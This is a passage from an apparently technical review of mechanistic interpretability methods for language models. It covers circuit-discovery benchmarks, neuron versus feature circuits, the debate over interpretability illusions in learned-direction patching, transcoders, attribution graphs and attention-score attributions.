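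They tested the method on the name task in GPT-2 small. The correct name received the most credit on 97 of 100 prompts, and the method recovered the three known connections between groups of attention heads. A high score for the correct name is weak evidence, because the model copies that name to its output, so they also compared the two mentions of the other name. The first mention kept its credit, while the second, which the model uses to detect the repetition, lost it. This contrast disappeared when all the names were different, and it also appeared in Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

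Those results support the method's treatment of attention more than that of MLPs, since most of the components known to matter in this task are attention heads. A task like the greater-than comparison, where late MLPs produce the answer, would test the MLP treatment better. The equations are written for plain MLPs, and extending them to gated MLPs would require a convention for dividing the product of the two branches.

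### Which methods recover circuits best

One standard for these methods is agreement with single patches. Another is whether they find a set of connections that reproduces the model's behaviour when everything else takes its value from a different input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for the second standard. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and four tasks: the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

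For a circuit C, the full model N and a model ∅ with every component replaced, they define faithfulness from the logit difference m:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. Each method ranks the connections, and the benchmark uses the ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. One score is the area under the curve of f, which rewards finding components that help the model. The other is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better, and it also accounts for components that work against the right answer. The last column of the table gives the chance that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, measured on a small model that the team trained to contain a known circuit.

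| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Easy science, Llama 3.1 8B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Real patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| With gradients averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
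| With gradients averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Averaging gradients over five steps along a path between the two inputs did best overall across both scores. Averaging over activations at each layer sometimes did better, but the computation it needs also grows with the number of layers. Neither version always beat a single gradient. On the harder science questions, plain attribution patching scored 0.18, and the two averaged versions scored 0.22 and 0.37.

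Real patching was the best method for names in GPT-2 small but did badly in Qwen and on the known circuit, even though it measures the effects that the gradient methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, which may partly explain the poor results. It also tests connections one at a time, and the effect of removing several together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The gradient methods share that weakness. A method that closely matches real patching, as relevance patching does in GPT-2, may therefore still not find a good circuit.

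Methods that select whole components rather than connections scored poorly, partly because the benchmark counts a component as including all its outgoing connections. Estimates that used optimal constants as replacement values did about as well as those that used means, and both generally did worse than estimates that used activations from the matched input. This doesn't settle which replacement is best in general, because the benchmark also uses matched inputs to evaluate the circuits.

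These results, which Mueller and colleagues published when they launched the benchmark, don't include AtP\* or relevance patching. The circuits in this comparison also treat each MLP as a single unit, so a method can score well by identifying which MLPs matter and what they connect to, without finding the neurons responsible or dividing credit correctly inside a gate.

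## Neurons, directions and learned features as units of intervention

Most of the interventions so far act on whole MLPs, whose outputs mix many kinds of information. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and only a few may matter to the behaviour under study. To change one thing, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, an experimenter can intervene on single neurons, on directions that combine many neurons, or on features that a separately trained network extracts.

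### Neurons with unrelated functions

A single neuron may contribute to several unrelated computations. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons if only a few concepts are relevant to any given text. It can do so by spreading each concept over several neurons and reusing those neurons for other concepts, which researchers call superposition. Removing one neuron then affects every concept it helps represent.

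Training a model to activate fewer neurons at a time doesn't necessarily make each neuron respond to only one kind of text. In the January 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Brian Chen and Chris Olah describe a one-layer model with very sparse activations. One of its neurons responded mainly to "it's", "and/" and phrases like "many of", and no other neuron distinguished between them. The model still made sensible predictions after each, because its output combined the neuron's contribution with the rest of the residual stream. An experimenter looking only at the MLP could not have told the three cases apart.

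In a second model, the MLP's output replaced the residual stream instead of adding to it. One neuron there activated weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy". The model predicted words like "was" after a weak activation and "acy" after a strong one. Chen and Olah give a formula for how one activation x could represent three exclusive options, with logits of x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8:

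| Activation x | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | B |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | C |

Ablating such a neuron could be very misleading. If the inputs are half A and half C, the neuron's mean activation is 2, so mean ablation makes the model predict B every time. This would be an extreme case of what Li and Janson call spoofing. However, the restrictions on the second model severely limited its performance, so although the example shows that a neuron can behave this way, it may not be typical of neurons in ordinary models.

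### Circuits made of neurons

Many researchers stopped using neurons to trace circuits because of superposition. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that these researchers gave up on neurons too early. They compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct a vector from a few active features chosen from a much larger set.

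Arora and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". They ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked as the circuit and set the others to their mean activations. On 40 new pairs, they measured faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit alone matches the full model, and completeness, which is 0 if removing the circuit does as much damage as removing everything.

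Earlier comparisons had treated each coordinate of an MLP's output vector as a neuron. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the MLP's last matrix instead, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, while the last matrix mixes the neurons into coordinates with no special meaning.

Neurons still did slightly worse than learned features when the team ranked units with integrated gradients. Relevance patching eliminated this difference, and about 200 neurons, counted separately at each position, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. The team also ranked the connections between neurons, and got the best results by blocking gradients through the MLPs in between, so that each score measured only a direct effect. About 100,000 connections gave a faithfulness of over 80%.

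A second experiment used questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the method selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Scaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

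This is good evidence that neurons can be a practical unit for some tasks. But a neuron that matters for agreement may also do something unrelated on other text, so the result doesn't refute superposition. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand, so their match with the groups found in earlier work on learned features is weaker evidence than a blind match would be. The sixth group, for the general idea of a state, didn't change the top answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

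### Patching along a direction

If a concept is spread over many neurons, an experimenter can patch the combination that represents it and leave everything else alone. For a direction v of length 1, and activations h_A and h_B from two prompts, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

The patch replaces the activation's component along v in prompt B with the one from prompt A and leaves all other components unchanged. The usual way to find v is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains it by gradient descent so that the patched model answers as if the concept had changed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general form of DAS, which learns an invertible transformation of the activations and patches some of the transformed coordinates.

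Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed without finding anything the model normally uses. A successful direction must differ between the two prompts, and it must be able to affect the output. An ideal direction has both properties because it represents the concept. But the optimiser can also get each property from a different place, by adding together two unrelated directions:

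- A *disconnected* direction differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. An MLP has many of these. In GPT-2 small, its last matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions disappear.
- A *dormant* direction could affect the output but has nearly the same value in both prompts, so it normally does nothing.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and the output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The network resembles an MLP in a transformer if h₁ and h₂ are treated as neurons and h₃ as the residual stream that bypasses them. The table shows the results of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

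| Patch | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second neuron only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both neurons | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 across both neurons | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Residual stream only | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The first neuron is disconnected and the second is dormant. Patching along their sum sets h₁ + h₂ to 5, as in the other run, but keeps h₁ − h₂ at 1. This makes h₁ equal 3 and h₂ equal 2, although h₂ is 0 for every real input. The output is then exactly what it would be if the MLP carried the value of x, even though the MLP doesn't carry it.

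### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small's name task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but earlier work had found it contributes little. They trained one direction in this MLP's activations and another in the residual stream just after it, then tested both on new names and sentence templates. A 100% cut in the logit difference means the model no longer prefers either name on average.

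| What the patch replaces | Cut in logit difference | Share of predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

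Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the original answer, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the model's preference for that answer. Most of that effect depended on the disconnected part of the direction, which has no effect by itself. The effect of patching the direction in the residual stream hardly depended on its disconnected part, defined here as the part that doesn't affect the main name-copying heads. The residual-stream direction also closely matched the direction that those heads are most sensitive to, so Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation of the signal.

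After replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, they also found a direction with an even stronger effect. A random MLP can't have learned to represent the position of a name, so a successful patch inside an MLP is not enough to show that the MLP represents the concept.

The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL, where patching along one direction in an MLP could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from "Paris" to "Rome", even though patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. Makelov and colleagues then showed that ROME's weight edits are approximately equivalent to interventions along one direction that also rely on a disconnected part. This could explain why Hase and colleagues were able to edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not located them, since an edit may create a new path through an MLP whether or not that MLP stores the fact.

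### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They first apply the test to the toy network in its original form, where all three numbers belong to one hidden layer. The third number carries x to the output, so the direction (0, 0, 1) is faithful. But its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), and patching with the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore count this faithful direction as an illusion too.

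This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because it uses the remainder at its reduced length. If the remainder has length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output rises to 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the discrepancy larger, but it makes it smaller. The illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, though, because only one direction affects the network's single output, so the original toy network can't show whether the test works. In the version above, where the third number is in the residual stream, removing the disconnected part leaves only the second neuron, and patching that neuron has no effect, as the test requires.

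Wu and colleagues' broader argument is stronger. Real inputs produce activations in only part of the space, and that part may include directions that the next matrix ignores. Faithful representations can therefore have disconnected parts, so finding one doesn't prove that a patch is misleading. Wu and colleagues regard these cases as facts about the geometry of distributed representations.

They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of predictions. However, the patch cut the average logit difference of about 3.5 by 46.7%, or about 1.6, which is not a tiny effect. A similar percentage cut can be tiny when the initial difference is small. For example, a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the logit difference by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually contribute to a signal, so one can matter without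 changing the answer by itself.

The criticism of the factual experiment is fair. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so training may have fitted it only to produce that answer. The name experiment doesn't have this problem.

The two groups agree more than their exchange suggests. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the name task, it flipped 70% of predictions when applied to the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4% when applied to that layer's MLP activations. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position, and Makelov and colleagues agree. Wu and colleagues would take the 4% to mean that the search failed, while Makelov and colleagues worry that someone who saw only the change in logits would think it had succeeded.

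Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the patch's effect. The patch may activate a route that has no role in the model, or it may separate two real effects that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent but find the second implausible, because the same pattern should appear in almost any MLP between two components that communicate. The experiment with random weights supports their view.

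### Later tests of learned directions

The more recent *Whose Effect Is It?* explains why a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation. It proves that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it, so if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must push the output in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 example, the direction's 46.7% and the whole MLP's −8% would imply that the rest contributes about −55%, although additivity may be a poor approximation for a change this large.

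Patching a learned direction can have a larger effect than changing the input itself, and much of this excess comes from how researchers train the direction. The usual objective rewards a larger effect even after the patch matches the effect of changing the input. In six small models tested on film reviews, patching one learned direction in the final residual vector had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of replacing the whole input. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess. A learned direction should therefore not count as better evidence just because its effect is larger.

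*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible, instead of optimising for the effect. The illusory direction splits up quantities that normally vary together, so this method should not select it. The paper also patches the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often optimisation finds dormant routes by adding such routes to four language models. Each added unit activates only when its input exceeds the highest value it reaches on any test prompt, so the models behave normally until someone intervenes. By switching the routes off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful patches depended on them. In the versions where the added routes produced visibly abnormal activity in individual units, 81%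 to 100% of DAS's successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" came mostly from those routes.

On the same task, two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than guessing at identifying patches that worked through an added route. A better test was to clamp each later MLP neuron to the range it reaches in normal runs with the same answer, then check whether the patched answer remained. This is similar to freezing the later MLPs but still lets them respond normally. The test worked well unless the added route kept every neuron within its usual range and only the combination of activations was unnatural.

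In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. Because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, this result supports the advice to patch there and doesn't contradict the finding about GPT-2's MLP. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found possible cases of such dependence in about 30% of the successes on an agreement task, but only when they barred DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The true rates could be higher, because the test can miss unnatural combinations.

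### Transcoders

The third kind of unit is a learned feature. A transcoder is a wide network that takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, using only a few active features at a time. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reconstructs the same activations that it receives. With u for the MLP's input and m for its output, a simple transcoder computes

f = ReLU(u W_enc + b_enc)

m̂ = f W_dec + b_dec

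and training minimises

‖m − m̂‖² + λ Σ_k f_k

The first term penalises prediction errors, and the second keeps most features at zero. Each feature has one column of W_enc, which determines what activates it, and one row of W_dec, which it adds to the residual stream when active. A larger λ gives fewer active features but usually a less accurate prediction.

Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported early experiments with transcoders in the January 2024 *Circuits Updates*. They found it unclear whether transcoder features were easier to interpret than sparse autoencoder features. However, transcoders make circuits easier to trace. One feature's output vector and a later feature's input vector both belong to the residual stream, so their dot product directly shows how strongly the first feature affects the second.

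*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input from one layer but can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Training minimises the prediction errors of all the layers together. If several consecutive MLPs strengthen the same signal, a single feature can represent it, which shortens the circuit. However, a feature no longer corresponds to any particular MLP, so switching it off is not the same as ablating part of one layer.

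### Attribution graphs and error nodes

Replacing the MLPs with transcoder features removes one source of nonlinearity between features. Attention weights and normalization scales also depend on the input, so Ameisen and colleagues hold them at their values from the original run. For that prompt, everything between one feature's output and another's input is then a fixed linear calculation:

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × fixed connection strength from s to t

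Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3. An attention head carries its output to a later position, where it connects to a "Texas" feature with strength 0.2 and so contributes 0.6. If other features contribute 0.5 and the bias is −0.1, the "Texas" feature receives a total input of 1.0. Because the contributions add, it is clear how much credit each one gets, unlike inside an ordinary MLP. The only remaining nonlinearity is in whether each feature activates.

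An attribution graph records these effects for one prompt. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* calculates the direct effect of each active feature and input token on the other features and the output logits. It also lets users set features to chosen values and see how the output changes. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia.

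When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer model with the transcoder, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. To trace a particular prompt, they therefore add error nodes, which contain the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. With these nodes, the replacement model reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt.

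The error nodes guarantee this exact match whatever the features are, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. An error node also has no inputs in the graph, so any path that reaches one ends there without an explanation. The correction holds only for the original run. If an experimenter switches off a feature, the real MLPs may respond in ways that the fixed errors and attention weights don't reflect, so this test needs to use the original model.

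Arora and colleagues' main argument for trying neurons first is that neuron circuits need no error nodes, because the neurons are part of the model. They replicated the Dallas circuit that researchers at Anthropic had used cross-layer transcoders to find in a different model, and their version contained the same broad steps.

### Similar features with different effects

Researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it and the words whose logits it raises most. In a 2026 test of how well these names predict causal effects, Goel and colleagues asked a model for the colour of grass. Two active cross-layer features appeared to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other did not change it.

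The features' connections to later features explained the difference. The feature that had no effect connected to features for colour codes in computer programs. When the researchers asked for the hex code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The other feature connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green".

Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions, in which only one feature changed the answer when suppressed. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

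| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes most | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were hardly better than guessing, and the connections helped only modestly. These scores suggest that a plausible name on an active feature is weak evidence that the feature affects the answer. The test covered only ten groups, chosen because their features were easy to confuse, so it doesn't measure how often feature names mislead in general. The transcoder's links contain some causal information, but researchers still have to intervene to confirm it.

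### Explaining where attention looks

Attribution graphs have the opposite gap to attention masking, because they break down the MLPs' computation but treat where each head attends as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a strong link from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

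Their solution, QK attributions, breaks down the attention score. Apart from normalization, the query and the key are both linear functions of the residual stream. If features represent the stream at each position, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j (activation of i at the query) × (activation of j at the key) × (the head's weight for the pair) + bias and error terms

Suppose a head gives the pair "yellow" and "banana" a weight of 0.5. If their activations are 2 and 3, the pair adds 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 to the attention score. A pair with a negative weight lowers the score and makes the head less likely to attend there.

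To connect these scores to the graph, Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each link. This is difficult with transcoder features many layers apart, because the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance. They therefore use sparse autoencoder features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer. This gives up the main advantage of transcoders, which is that links through MLPs are linear.

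In one case study, researchers asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and "No" when "red" replaced "yellow". The researchers had expected the model to recall the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. In both graphs, features at the word "banana" strongly affected the answer, but the differences between those features didn't explain why the answers differed.

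The difference was in which heads carried the information. Concordance heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and discordance heads did so when they didn't. "Yellow" and "banana" raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. The concordance heads then activated features for a plausible statement, which led to "Yes", and the discordance heads activated features for an inconsistent one, which led to "No".

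To test this, Kamath and colleagues kept the question about yellow but changed the query input to these heads, strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of one head of either kind could also change the answer. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", so they seem to check more than colours. The query intervention is stronger evidence than the graph alone because it changed both the attention and the answer as predicted.

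The method still leaves parts of the computation unexplained. It breaks down each attention score separately, but the softmax makes positions compete, so a head may attend to one word because another has a low score. Error nodes also hide parts of the computation. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, QK attributions showed that heads attended to features marking the correct answer, but not much of how the model had computed those features, because of the errors. In the "Aunt Sally" example, stopping the model from predicting "Sally" required intervening on 3% to 10% of all heads. Freezing the other heads' attention cut that number by more than half, which suggests self-repair.

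### Combining attention and MLP computation in one feature

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe multitoken transcoders, whose features can both move information and transform it. Each feature has three parts:

1. An encoder calculates the feature's activation at every source position, as in an ordinary transcoder.
2. A fixed, learned combination of the original heads' attention patterns carries the activation to other positions. It can also include a pattern in which each position attends only to itself, so that a feature can do the work of an MLP.
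3. A decoder adds the feature's output vector at the positions where the activation arrives.

Training minimises the error in predicting either the attention output or the residual stream after the whole layer, with a penalty that keeps the features sparse. Switching off one of these features removes both the information it moves and the transformation that goes with it. This is closer to masking attention and an MLP together than switching off any of the other units, although the intervention is made in an approximation of the layer.

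Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. Many features stayed at one position, like MLP features, when the target was the residual stream after the whole layer, but far fewer did when the target was the attention output alone. Restricting each feature to a single head usually required two to four times as many active features for the same error and made the features harder to interpret. This suggests that attention spreads some functions over several heads, much as MLPs can spread concepts over several neurons, so masking one head may remove only part of a function.

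The researchers present these results as preliminary. Multitoken transcoders also take their attention patterns from the original model, so they can show what a feature moves and where, but not why the heads attend there. QK attributions address that question. Kamath and colleagues considered using multitoken transcoder features for these attributions, but chose sparse autoencoders because the transcoders' errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.
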